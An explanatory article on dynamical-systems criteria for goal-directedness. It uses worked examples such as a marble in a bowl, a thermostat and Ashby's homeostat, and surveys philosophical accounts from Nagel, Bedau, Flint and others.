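# Lyapunov functions and attractors as criteria for goal-directedness

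## Attractors, Lyapunov functions and the idea that a goal is where a system settles

Attractors and Lyapunov functions belong to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time under a fixed rule. An attractor is a set of states that a system stays in once there and returns to from every nearby state. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls along every path until the system reaches a given point or set. Engineers use both to show that a machine will come to rest where they want it to.

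Since the 1940s, some cyberneticians, philosophers of biology and AI alignment researchers have also used this mathematics to test whether a process has a goal. On their view, a process pursues a goal when it ends up in the same state from many starting points and despite interference, and that state is the goal. Applying the test doesn't require looking inside the process or assuming it has desires. The view has difficulty with processes that keep moving, such as a heartbeat, walking, and some methods of training neural networks that circle around a solution for as long as they run.

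### The vocabulary on one equation

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that fixes how the state changes over time. Let the state be a single number x and let the rule be

dx/dt = −x.

Under this rule x moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. A system that starts at 8 follows the path x(t) = 8e^(−t), so it is at 2.94 after one unit of time and at 1.08 after two. Zero is a fixed point, a state in which nothing changes any more. It is also an attractor. Its basin of attraction, meaning all the starting states from which the system ends up there, is the whole number line. (Strictly, x gets ever closer to zero without touching it; "reaching" a state will include this.)

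For a Lyapunov function take V = x². The chain rule gives

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere except at zero. V therefore falls until x is zero, and one can see this without solving the equation for the path. That is the point of the method, since most rules of any interest have no solution that anyone can write down. A falling number is not quite enough, though. Under the rule dx/dt = 1 the quantity e^(−x) falls for ever while x runs off to infinity. To prove that a system settles, the function must also have its lowest value on the target and rise on every side of it, as x² does around zero.

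An invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves, though it need not attract the system from outside. For dx/dt = −x, the interval from −1 to 1 and the single point zero are both invariant sets. Zero is also invariant for dx/dt = x, because a system placed exactly there stays, but a system placed at 0.001 moves ever farther from zero. In *Dynamic primitives in the control of locomotion*, Hogan and Sternad (2013) require an attractor to be both invariant and attractive, where attractive means that a system starting close enough converges to the set. An attractor can be a single point or a closed loop, and a closed loop that nearby paths approach is called a limit cycle.

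Motion in a loop needs a state with at least two numbers, such as a pair (x, y) with dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. This state travels around a circle centred on the origin and returns to its starting point every 2π units of time. A push moves it to a bigger or smaller circle, where it stays. Each circle is therefore a neutral cycle, which means a closed loop surrounded by other closed loops. The motion shows recurrence, which means that the state repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point without settling. Neither the centre nor any single circle has a Lyapunov function, because the function would have to keep falling as the state moved around nearby circles, yet return to its starting value after each lap.

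The last term is the time average, which is the limit of a quantity's mean along the path as the stretch of time grows. With dx/dt = −x, the time average of x is zero from every start, since the early part of the path counts for less and less. On the circles, the time average of x is also zero for every radius r, but the time average of x² is r²/2, which depends on where the system started.

### How settling came to stand for purpose

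The proposal goes back to a short paper by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for calculating where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one.

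In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour as passive or active. In passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone, the object is not the source of the energy it puts out. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as "a final condition" in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining error corrects the next movement. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a target-seeking torpedo.

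The paper discusses cyclic motion twice and reaches different conclusions. It argues that a clock has no purpose of its own because its movement, however orderly, leads to no specific final condition. The second example is a machine that chases a moving light with too little damping. It overshoots, receives a stronger correction, overshoots further the other way and misses. The paper compares this machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Here the paper takes it for granted that there is a goal, which the patient fails to reach. But the motion alone doesn't show whether there is a goal. The authors know what the patient is trying to do because somebody asked the patient to do it.

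Philosophers then tried to state the idea without mentioning purpose. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who analysed goal-direction in this way. Two terms from that discussion are still used, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to a state if it can reach that state by different routes and from different starting points. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, takes this concept from a 1947 work of Braithwaite's. Persistence is the ability to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep the system from that state. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood. When it drifts from about 90 per cent, the kidneys change the rate at which they remove water and the muscles change the rate at which they release it.

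In dynamical terms, plasticity is a wide basin of attraction, meaning that the system reaches the same end from many starting points. Biologists call this equifinality. Persistence is the system's return after a push. If the rule governing the system stays fixed, the two are nearly equivalent, because the state just after a push is another starting state. Nagel thought the two together were insufficient for goal-directedness. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Nagel adopted a further, rather obscure condition from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, to exclude cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The difficulty of excluding such cases is known as the equilibrium problem.

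These writers disagreed about whether a goal-directed process has to come to rest. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose view Okasha sets beside Nagel's, held that a goal is an endpoint whose attainment stops the process, as when a salmon reaches its home stream. The cybernetic tradition, as Bedau summarises it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, required only that a system approach its goal asymptotically or oscillate around it. Allowing oscillation would admit many processes that never settle.

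### Three modern versions

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, builds the attractor into the definition of a goal. In the model, individuals jump at random between coarse states, and at each step a function of an individual's past and the environment's past assigns one state as its goal. Butterfield requires that an individual that enters its goal stays there forever, and that the function keeps assigning that state as the goal. Together, Butterfield writes, these conditions "encode the idea that a goal-state is an attractor". However, they guarantee only that an individual stays in its goal after reaching it. It gets there by chance, provided the jumps are random enough to hit the goal eventually, and Butterfield concedes that a process with no mechanism for reducing error hardly deserves the names "control" or "feedback". The model also rules out by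 definition any goal that a process reaches, leaves and reaches again.

Catsigeras (2018), *Coalitions of pulse-interacting dynamical units*, studies such a process mathematically, in networks whose units affect one another by sudden pulses, like fireflies that come to flash together. Each unit has a Lyapunov function, which Catsigeras calls its satisfaction level, and a threshold, which is its goal. Satisfaction rises where the Lyapunov functions defined above fall, but a minus sign converts one into the other. Below the threshold, a unit's satisfaction rises at a rate that never drops below some positive minimum. When it reaches the threshold, it resets to zero and starts rising again. The main theorem is that if every pulse raises the receiving unit's satisfaction and the network is large enough, then from any initial state all the units reach their goals at the same instant, infinitely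 many times. The network is large enough if the square root of the number of units is at least one plus the highest threshold divided by the weakest pulse. With thresholds of 1 and pulses of 0.01, that requires at least 10,201 units.

So the "goal" here is a state that the unit enters for an instant and then leaves. "Satisfaction" and "goal" are labels for a mathematical model, and the theorem does not depend on them. But their use shows that someone can reason with Lyapunov functions without thinking of goals as states where a system settles.

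The version that alignment researchers know best is broader than either. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from anywhere in a wide basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target states, even when perturbed along the way. Flint considers the whole system, without first separating an agent from the thing it acts on. Builders shut in a chamber with materials and a blueprint form such a system, because if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water, which Daniel Filan had raised as a counterexample to earlier definitions, does not qualify either. The cap keeps the molecules within a small set of arrangements, but this target set is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back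 a molecule that gets out.

Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If the current estimate is overwritten while the program is running, it can still reach the right answer. But the basin of attraction is narrower than Flint's essay says, because it doesn't include every number the computer can represent. With the code as printed, an estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, an estimate of 0 makes the program stop there because the slope is zero, and an estimate of 100 makes the estimates diverge to infinity. The start at −1 shows that the function can fall at every step while the system settles in the wrong place.

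Flint grades optimizing systems on three scales:

- Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system, and how hard, before it stops heading for the target. A ball in a valley copes with being moved. Add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, and the pair also copes with a barrier across the slope.
- Duality is the extent to which one can pick out a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. A robot carrying a vase divides neatly in this way, and a tree does not divide at all.
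- Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a different target, with its robustness intact, by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells will do it for the robot. No change that small gives the ball a new valley floor.

A review appended to the essay objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant, since a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot change where it ends up. This is right for a single push, and it is the same point as the overlap between plasticity and persistence, but pushes that keep coming can hold a system away from its target indefinitely. The reviewer's more fundamental objection is that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to learn. A test of convergence under one fixed rule does not measure that ability.

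Applying any such definition requires first deciding what to measure and what counts as settling, as a recent study of Lenia shows. Lenia is a smooth relative of Conway's Game of Life in which blob-like patterns glide across a grid. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) take up Francis Heylighen's proposal that goal-directedness is convergence to an attractor. They collected 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern and computed a typical profile from them. Then they blanked out small patches of the grid under the pattern. They counted the pattern as recovered once its distance from the typical profile, averaged over five consecutive frames, was within the range of the snapshots. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blanked-out regions, and after a disturbance a pattern often regained its shape while heading in a new direction. By this measure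 the pattern has settled even though it is still moving and may have changed direction, because Cool and colleagues left position and heading out of the measure. They regard it as an open question whether the geometry of basins is enough to ground a general measure of goal-directedness.

### Five criteria

These proposals, and the looser ones that people fall back on when a system will not settle, come down to five criteria.

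1. The fixed-function criterion: a function that somebody named in advance, such as a stated loss, falls along every path.
2. The Lyapunov criterion: some function or other falls along every path until the system reaches a given point or set. Nobody needs to have named it beforehand.
3. The attractor criterion: there is an attractor smaller than its basin.
4. The invariant-set criterion: there is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.
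5. The average criterion: time averages come out the same from every starting state.

These tests cannot be ranked from strictest to most lenient, as three simple rules show. Two of the rules appeared above. The third, dx/dt = x − x³, has stable fixed points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0, from which the slightest push sends the system toward 1 or −1.

| Criterion | dx/dt = −x | dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x | dx/dt = x − x³ |
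|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function: x² (x² + y² in the plane) | Falls | Stays constant | Rises between −1 and 1, except at 0; falls beyond them |
| Some Lyapunov function | Yes: x², for the point 0 | None, short of taking the whole plane as the target | Yes: x⁴/4 − x²/2, for the set −1, 0, 1 |
| Attractor smaller than its basin | Yes: 0 | No | Yes: 1 and −1 |
| Invariant set | Yes: 0, among others | Yes: every circle | Yes: each fixed point, among others |
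| Same average position from every start | Yes: 0 | Yes: the centre | No: 1, −1 or 0 |

The fixed-function criterion is usually the hardest to pass, since a system may settle even though the named function goes up and down. A damped pendulum's distance from its lowest point rises and falls on every swing, although friction drains its energy throughout. But a system can also pass without having an attractor. Flint discusses a person who works to make money and remarks that a bank balance has no upper limit, so there is a gradient but no fixed point. If the balance only ever grows, its negative keeps falling, which meets the criterion even though the person never settles.

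The gap between the Lyapunov and attractor criteria is smaller. If a function has its lowest value on the target and falls as the system moves from anywhere nearby, the target is an attractor, and under mild conditions such a function can be constructed for any attractor. Allowing the target to be a set rather than a single state can weaken the test, because a large enough set makes it easy to pass. With such a set, a theorem of Charles Conley's gives a falling function for a very wide class of systems. Both criteria require the system to reach the same end from different starting points, as well as to stay there. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) treats this convergence as the mark of a goal, using the example of a football that finishes in the net wherever in the stadium it begins. A system with this property has to pass the information about where it began to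 something outside itself.

Every attractor is an invariant set by definition, but an invariant set need not attract nearby states, as the capped bottle shows. Every system meets the invariant-set criterion trivially, because no system ever leaves the set of all its possible states. The criterion therefore has content only when somebody specifies a set worth staying in. For an organism, that could be the set of states in which it is viable. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as an organism's tendency to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that keep it viable. Maintaining those conditions requires only an invariant set, but recovering them also requires attraction.

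Unlike the others, the average criterion does not require the system to settle. The circling system passes for average position although it never settles and never returns to its old circle after a push. The rule with two resting places settles from every start but fails, because the average depends on which of them the system ends up in. The average may also lie somewhere the system never goes. On a circle of radius 10, the average position is the centre, and the state is always 10 away from it. The result also depends on which quantity one averages, since the circling system passes for x but fails for x².

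None of the five, then, denies goals to everything that cycles. A limit cycle is an attractor, and it can have a Lyapunov function that measures how far the state is from the loop. All cycles do fail a narrower and more popular test, which requires the system to settle at a point. Mayr and Butterfield build this requirement into their accounts, and machine learning researchers often assume it. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, here to reach whatever state it has been given as a goal. After training, each state leads to exactly one next state, so the states divide into attractors and their basins. The program succeeds if its path reaches the goal and stays there, and fails if the path gets caught in a loop elsewhere. One measure of its competence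 is the share of all states that lie in the goal's basin.

That verdict is reasonable when somebody has fixed the goal in advance. The loop then counts as a failure to reach the goal, as the patient's swinging hand does, and not as evidence that there never was one. The verdict is harder to defend when we have to infer the goal from the motion. Hogan and Sternad point out that in a simple class of electrical oscillators, changing one parameter is enough to turn steady convergence to a point into a sustained oscillation. If goals are resting points, changing that parameter removes the goal. Similarly, two neural networks that train against each other can converge with one setting and cycle with another. It is unclear whether the training that cycles lacks a goal or whether settling at a point is the wrong test for having one.

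## A marble in a bowl: convergence without a goal

*What does it mean to be an agent?* states the attractor view that goal-directed processes are those that lead to stable end states and maintain them, and that "the end state itself is the goal". The article is about organisms and other self-regulating systems. But a marble rolling around in a bowl also reaches a stable end state, and hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

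### How the marble passes

Take a cross-section through a shallow bowl. Let x be the marble's horizontal distance from the lowest point, negative on the left, and let v be its velocity. Gravity pulls the marble back roughly in proportion to x, and friction slows it in proportion to v. In units that make the other constants equal to one,

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − cv,

where c is the strength of the friction. The marble's energy has one part that depends on its height and another that depends on its speed: E = x²/2 + v²/2. It changes at the rate

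dE/dt = x · dx/dt + v · dv/dt = xv + v(−x − cv) = −cv².

Friction therefore reduces the marble's energy whenever it moves. The loss pauses at the end of each swing, where v is zero, but the slope immediately sets the marble moving again. The energy stops falling for good only when the marble is at rest at the bottom, so E is a Lyapunov function and that state is an attractor. With c = 0.2, a marble released at a distance of 1 swings across and back to a distance of about 0.53, with 28 per cent of its original energy.

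The basin of attraction includes every state in which the marble has too little energy to get over the rim. The marble is plastic in Nagel's sense, because it reaches the bottom from any side and any height, and persistent, because it returns after a tap. It also passes all five criteria. Its energy is a function that anyone could have named in advance, the bottom is an attractor and so an invariant set, and the average position is the bottom from every start inside the rim. Without friction, the energy would stay constant and the marble would never settle, so if convergence gave a system its goal, the marble would have a goal only because of friction.

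The simplest response to the equilibrium problem is to count all such systems as goal-directed, which Nagel rejected because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty system would be assigned the wrong goal. Suppose that a disease makes the kidneys hold the blood at 80 per cent water instead of 90. The blood now returns to 80 per cent after every disturbance, so 80 per cent is its goal by this test, although a doctor would say that the kidneys are failing to hold it at 90.

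Another possible reply is that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in where it ends up. Bedau objects that there would then be no goal-directed systems without humans, and that organisms nobody has discovered would have no goals. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough, since a person can care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without that giving the marble a goal.

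### Nagel's condition and its repairs

Orthogonality, the condition that Nagel added to exclude the marble, requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Consider a chicken pecking at a grain. No law of nature prevents a chicken from pecking to the left of the grain, and if this one pecks accurately, that is because of how it is built. The force that returns the marble, by contrast, follows directly from where the marble is. ("Variable" must mean an influence such as a force here. The marble's position and velocity are independent in Nagel's sense, since it can pass a given point at any speed.)

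Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries the possible readings in turn. The simplest requires at least two independent variables of any kind. That excludes an ideal marble or pendulum, which only gravity governs. It doesn't exclude a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, or a pendulum under a balloon, where gravity varies with the balloon's altitude. Neither seems any more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, because they are affected by things like air resistance.

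With the rubber band and the balloon, only gravity brings the bob back. Requiring two independent restoring forces for a goal would exclude this case and keep Nagel's example, in which the kidneys and the muscles both correct the water content of the blood. But it would also admit a steel bob with a magnet beneath it, which has no goal even though gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to coordinate would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude Nagel's example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood.

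Perhaps the independence should hold between the forces that push a system away and the forces that bring it back. Every pendulum fails this condition, because its push and its return balance. Any goal-directed system in working order also fails it, since persistence consists in that balance. Nagel therefore made an exception for balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that throttles a steam engine when it runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the machine's construction links the two, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble likewise stops returning after a push if the bowl is shattered, so its return also depended on how the parts fitted together, and the marble in its bowl meets the condition as well as the steam engine does.

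The last proposal comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who held that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies that a pendulum remains a pendulum however indirect its causal connections are. In his example, a steel bob hangs by a rubber band over an electromagnet, and this pendulum hangs from the bob of another. The apparatus sits in a chamber without gravity. A waterfall outside powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature and so the length of the rubber band.

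These examples show that complexity as such doesn't produce a goal. They are weaker evidence against a criterion that specifies what the complexity must achieve. The traffic on the bridge does nothing to bring the bob back. The magnet under the steel bob does help, but it pulls no harder if something interferes with gravity. A woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree flies to the next, but none of the pendulums switches methods like that when one fails. The pendulums alone don't provide a general argument against any condition on a system's dynamics, though Bedau refers to one made in another paper.

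### Value as the missing ingredient

In Bedau's view, the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom isn't good for the marble or for anything else. Something is good for a beneficiary, in his fairly strict sense, only if the beneficiary has interests of its own, the benefit promotes them, and the benefit doesn't depend on the value that a third party places on the beneficiary. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex over a bathtub drain, because nothing can go well or badly for a vortex, even though it lasts only as long as water keeps coming.

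To test the idea, Bedau changes the marble's circumstances but not its dynamics. In one case, a creature keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable it is. In both cases the marble's behaviour benefits someone, and the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that being part of a larger system isn't enough by itself, since a solar system could contain something like a marble in a bowl without any goals being involved.

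The comparison changes two things, though. The creature and the people benefit from the marble and also have goals that it helps them reach, while the solar system has neither interests nor goals. To separate the two, we would need a marble that does some good without being anyone's organ or instrument. Suppose a stray marble rolls to the lowest point of a cracked saucer under a flowerpot and plugs the crack, and the plant survives a dry week on the water this saves. The marble's behaviour is good for the plant in the strict sense, but it would be odd to say that plugging the crack was the marble's goal. Bedau can accept this, because in a note to the paper he presents value as necessary but not sufficient for a goal.

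Value may not be necessary either. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recalls a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions. It may pursue them as persistently as a torpedo pursues a ship, though this does nobody any good. Bedau's note allows for systems that someone merely believed or intended to be of value, which would cover the weapon as a whole. But the weapon pursues something other than what its designer valued, so value can't be what makes these people its target.

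Bedau concludes that a system's dynamics do not determine whether it has a goal. Two marbles, one inside an animal and one in a kitchen, could obey the same equations, yet only the first would be part of a goal-directed system. A test based only on motion would not distinguish them, whether it used a Lyapunov function, an attractor or an average.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for a standard of good and bad within the dynamics. They ground an organism's norms in its self-maintenance, and treat goals as transient attractors in its sensorimotor activity, linked to that maintenance as means to ends. This excludes the marble, which does nothing to maintain itself or the bowl. But as an account of goals in general, it would also exclude the torpedo, which destroys itself when it reaches its target.

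### Energy, dispositions and surroundings

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor, but only one that is far from equilibrium. Equilibrium here means a state that a system can stay in when nothing flows through it. A marble at rest needs no supplies, whereas a living cell breaks down once its supplies run out. *Goal-directedness*, an older entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, makes a similar distinction based on effort. A stable system returns to equilibrium without doing work, but a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

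When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the push supplies the energy for its return, whereas a robot that puts a fallen marble back on a shelf draws on its own battery. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguished passive from active behaviour on the same basis.

But systems without goals can also depend on a flow of energy. The chamber in Bedau's contraption has no gravity, so only the electromagnet draws the bob to its resting place. The bob has this attractor only while the current flows, yet it is no nearer to having a goal. The bathtub vortex also forms again after someone stirs it, provided the water keeps running. Heylighen's own model cases are networks of chemical reactions that not only consume energy but also organise and maintain themselves. Heylighen offers them as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems, and so of the origin of life. If self-maintenance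 distinguishes these networks from the vortex, distance from equilibrium is only a precondition for goal-directedness.

*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a system that chooses its direction or appears to. It describes such systems in terms of circular causality, where outputs feed back into inputs. The marble already has circular causality, since in its equations position changes velocity and velocity changes position. One could also require a more specific causal structure behind the convergence, without requiring that anything in the system represent the end state. That structure would have to be specified, as Nagel tried to do with his condition.

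The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argues that goals, as we ordinarily understand them, have qualities that attractor states lack. His criterion is stricter: a system with goals must be able to represent a goal, choose it, commit to it and pursue it. The marble does none of these things. A problem for theories of this type, as Tugby points out, is that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to do much representing either.

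Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is a disposition, like fragility. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat wants a mouse but never reaches that end state, so a test that looks for past success may find no goal. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared can also give the wrong answer. If its owner offered it salmon at that moment, the cat would let the mouse go, even though it had been after a mouse until then. It would also go after a bowl of cream if there were one, though it isn't crouching there for cream. Adding "unless something interferes" to the claim that the cat would chase the mouse protects the claim from counterexamples but makes it empty. Tugby therefore suggests that directedness is a real property of the cat, which explains what the cat would do and does not depend on whether a mouse turns up.

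This helps with goals that a system never reaches, but not with the marble, which is disposed to return to the bottom of the bowl and does so plastically and persistently. On Tugby's account, plasticity and persistence make a disposition goal-directed. Tugby acknowledges that how plastic and persistent a disposition must be is an open question, and that a low threshold could make most or all dispositions count as goal-directed.

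Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, place the source of direction outside the thing that moves. A goal-directed entity is inside a larger physical structure, which they call a field, and the field guides it from wherever it is. A bacterium finds food because a gradient of nutrients surrounds it. The bacterium needs the right machinery to respond, but that machinery contains no information about where the food is. Persistence and plasticity are signs of such guidance but do not define it. Gravity also counts as a field, so a ball in a funnel is, in their words, "to some degree teleological", though a ball in a tube barely wider than itself is not.

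The ball in the tube gets to the bottom from any height, just as reliably as the ball in the funnel, but it has no room to leave its path and come back. Babcock and McShea hold that goals require this sort of freedom, because a lion that always caught the gazelle would have no need to try. Bumps in the funnel's surface give its ball a little freedom from outside. The bacterium has more, and some of it comes from within. It swims in a straight line, tumbles into a random new direction and swims on, and the gradient only lengthens the runs that happen to lead towards food. On their account, then, the marble counts as goal-directed, but not merely because it converges, since the ball in the tube converges too.

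### Accepting the marble as a weak case

*The ground of optimization* also counts the marble as an optimizing system, using the example of a ball in a valley. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or velocity changes, but not if its shape changes to a cube, which would not roll. Flint adds a robot that can get the ball past barriers, but the robot also introduces new ways to fail. Flipping one critical bit in its memory may disable it, and reversing a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point. Few changes that small would keep a ball on its own from reaching the bottom. Flint sees no sharp boundary between the two cases, only "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness".

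That claim is about optimization, and Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems. The smaller class includes a robot moving a ball to a destination but not a tree. The marble is therefore a counterexample only if someone reads Flint's definition of optimization as a definition of having a goal. The Dovetail research group takes much the same position in *Defining optimization*. Most people are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is neither. The group still counts such systems as optimizers but regards agents as the more interesting class.

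One reviewer of Flint's essay objects that an agent has to learn which world it is in, and defines agency as optimization plus learning. Without the learning requirement, the reviewer argues, a theory of dangerous optimizers has to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these risks need very different solutions.

The marble fails this standard because it doesn't learn, although in any bowl with a single dip it will find the lowest point with no prior information about where that is. If the bowl has a second, shallower dip partway up the side, a marble released just above that dip may come to rest there. If it does, it will come to rest there every time it is released from the same spot. Nothing that happens to the marble changes the rule by which it moves, whereas an agent that learns could use its earlier attempts to do better. The standard seems right as a condition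 on agency, but it is too strong as a condition on having a goal, because a simple target-seeking torpedo has a goal and doesn't learn.

If pursuing a goal is a matter of degree, convergence is enough for some degree of it, though perhaps a negligible one. Nagel's worry about a term that applies to everything is then much weaker, because such a term can still be informative. Every object has a temperature, and temperature still distinguishes hot objects from cold ones. Bedau would reply that the difference is one of kind, and that no amount of extra machinery gives a pendulum a goal. But most of the machinery in those examples does not help the pendulum recover, so it would not raise the pendulum much on a scale of robustness.

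Choosing a scale is harder. A marble in a crater a kilometre wide has a much larger basin than a marble in a teacup, but it doesn't recover from more kinds of disturbance. The marble in the crater is more goal-directed if the scale is the size of the basin. The two are equal if the scale is the number of dimensions along which they can be disturbed, and both score zero if it is the capacity to learn. None of these scales would help with the diseased kidneys, which might hold the blood at 80 per cent water as firmly as healthy kidneys hold it at 90, because measuring how strongly a system returns to a state gives no reason to think that the state is the right one.

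## A thermostat and Ashby's homeostat: keeping within a range

A thermostat is the standard example of a machine with a goal, but the temperature it controls never settles at a single value, whereas a marble in a bowl comes to rest and seems to have no goal.

Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on when a room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. The room warms at 3 degrees an hour with the heating on and cools at 2 degrees an hour with it off. Warming takes 40 minutes and cooling takes 60, so the cycle repeats every 100 minutes. The temperature averages 20 degrees because it changes at a steady rate in each direction, but it passes through 20 every 50 minutes without staying there. The system's state consists of the temperature and the switch position, since a room at 20 degrees may be warming or cooling.

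If someone opens a window, lets the room fall to 15 and closes the window again, the heating is already on and brings the room back to 19 in 80 minutes. If the sun heats the room to 24 instead, the heating stays off and the room cools to 21 in 90 minutes. The distance from the band is zero between 19 and 21, and elsewhere it is the number of degrees to the nearer edge. In both cases this distance keeps falling until it reaches zero, so it is a Lyapunov function for the band. No Lyapunov function exists for the point 20, because the temperature cycles every 100 minutes and the function would have to return to its old value each time instead of continuing to fall.

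Requiring a goal-directed system to settle at a point oddly favors an unheated room over one with a thermostat. If the heating is disconnected when it is 5 degrees outside, the room cools to 5 and stays there, so it has a point attractor. The heated room has none because its temperature keeps moving within a range.

When the weather changes, an unheated room's temperature changes with it, but a thermostat can keep a heated room between 19 and 21 degrees. The heater supplies 5 degrees an hour against a loss of 2. If a cold night doubles the loss to 4, the room warms at only 1 degree an hour and cools at 4, so each cycle takes 150 minutes, but the temperature stays within the same range. It falls below this range only if the loss exceeds 5. Because a change in the loss changes the rule that governs the system, this is a stronger kind of persistence than the marble's return after a tap.

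The band describes the goal better than the average does. A thermostat that switched on at 10 degrees and off at 30 would also give an average of 20, over cycles of 1,000 minutes, but the room would often be too cold or too hot for its owner.

### Ashby's regions

The British psychiatrist and early cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built a theory of the brain on ranges of this kind. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) remarks that many thermostats settle into a small regular oscillation. He cares mainly that one can put limits on the movement, and shows little interest in exactly what happens at the centre. If a bath set to 37 degrees is warmed to 40, one can predict that it will then stay between, say, 36 and 40. If the thermostat was assembled with one part reversed, the temperature might be limited only by the melting point of the thermostat's solder.

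Ashby defines stability relative to a chosen region of states. A path that starts in the region is stable if it never leaves, and the system is stable in that region if every path that starts there is stable. The same system may be stable in one region but not in another.

Ashby then argues that every stable system responds to a displacement by moving back, and that one may describe this behaviour as "goal-seeking". His examples include a thermostat whose setting someone keeps changing, so that the temperature follows the setting, and a radar-guided searchlight that tracks an aircraft. He also includes an ordinary pendulum, so he does not treat the equilibrium problem as an objection.

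But his definition doesn't imply that a system returns to its starting point. A ball on a level table stays wherever someone puts it. No path leaves the tabletop, so the ball is stable in that region, but it doesn't go back to where it was. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) separates the two ideas. A set of states is stable if the rule never leads out of it, which makes it an invariant set. A state of equilibrium is stable under a particular displacement if the system returns to that state afterwards. The ball isn't stable in this second sense. The displacement also has to be specified, because a pencil standing on its flat end may return upright after a tilt of 1 degree but fall over at 5.

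The later book is also more cautious about goals. It treats goal-seeking as one example of stable behaviour and points out that stability can do harm. A petrol fire that a fireman has half put out, for example, tends to return to full burning. Another example is causalgia, a severe pain that can follow the partial cutting of a nerve. On the explanation Ashby reports, impulses cross at the injury from the outgoing fibres to the incoming ones and return through the spinal cord, so the circuit keeps itself going. The circuit is stable when it carries few impulses and when it carries as many as it can, but not in between. If all stable behaviour were goal-seeking, the circuit's goal in the second of these states would be pain.

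### Essential variables and the homeostat

For a living thing, Ashby defines the region by its physiology. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect his survival, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30, he soon dies. Ashby calls variables like blood pressure essential, and an animal survives as long as all of them stay within their limits. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. Examples include shivering in the cold and a cat moving away from a fire as the flames rise and closer as they fall.

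Ashby wanted to know how a purely mechanical system could arrive at suitable behaviour that nobody had built into it, as a kitten learns how close to sit to a fire. He constructed a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his answer.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit puts out a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre, and that current turns the magnets of the other three. The settings on each connection determine which way the current pushes and how strongly. Depending on these settings, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing outwards faster and faster as their deviations amplify one another.

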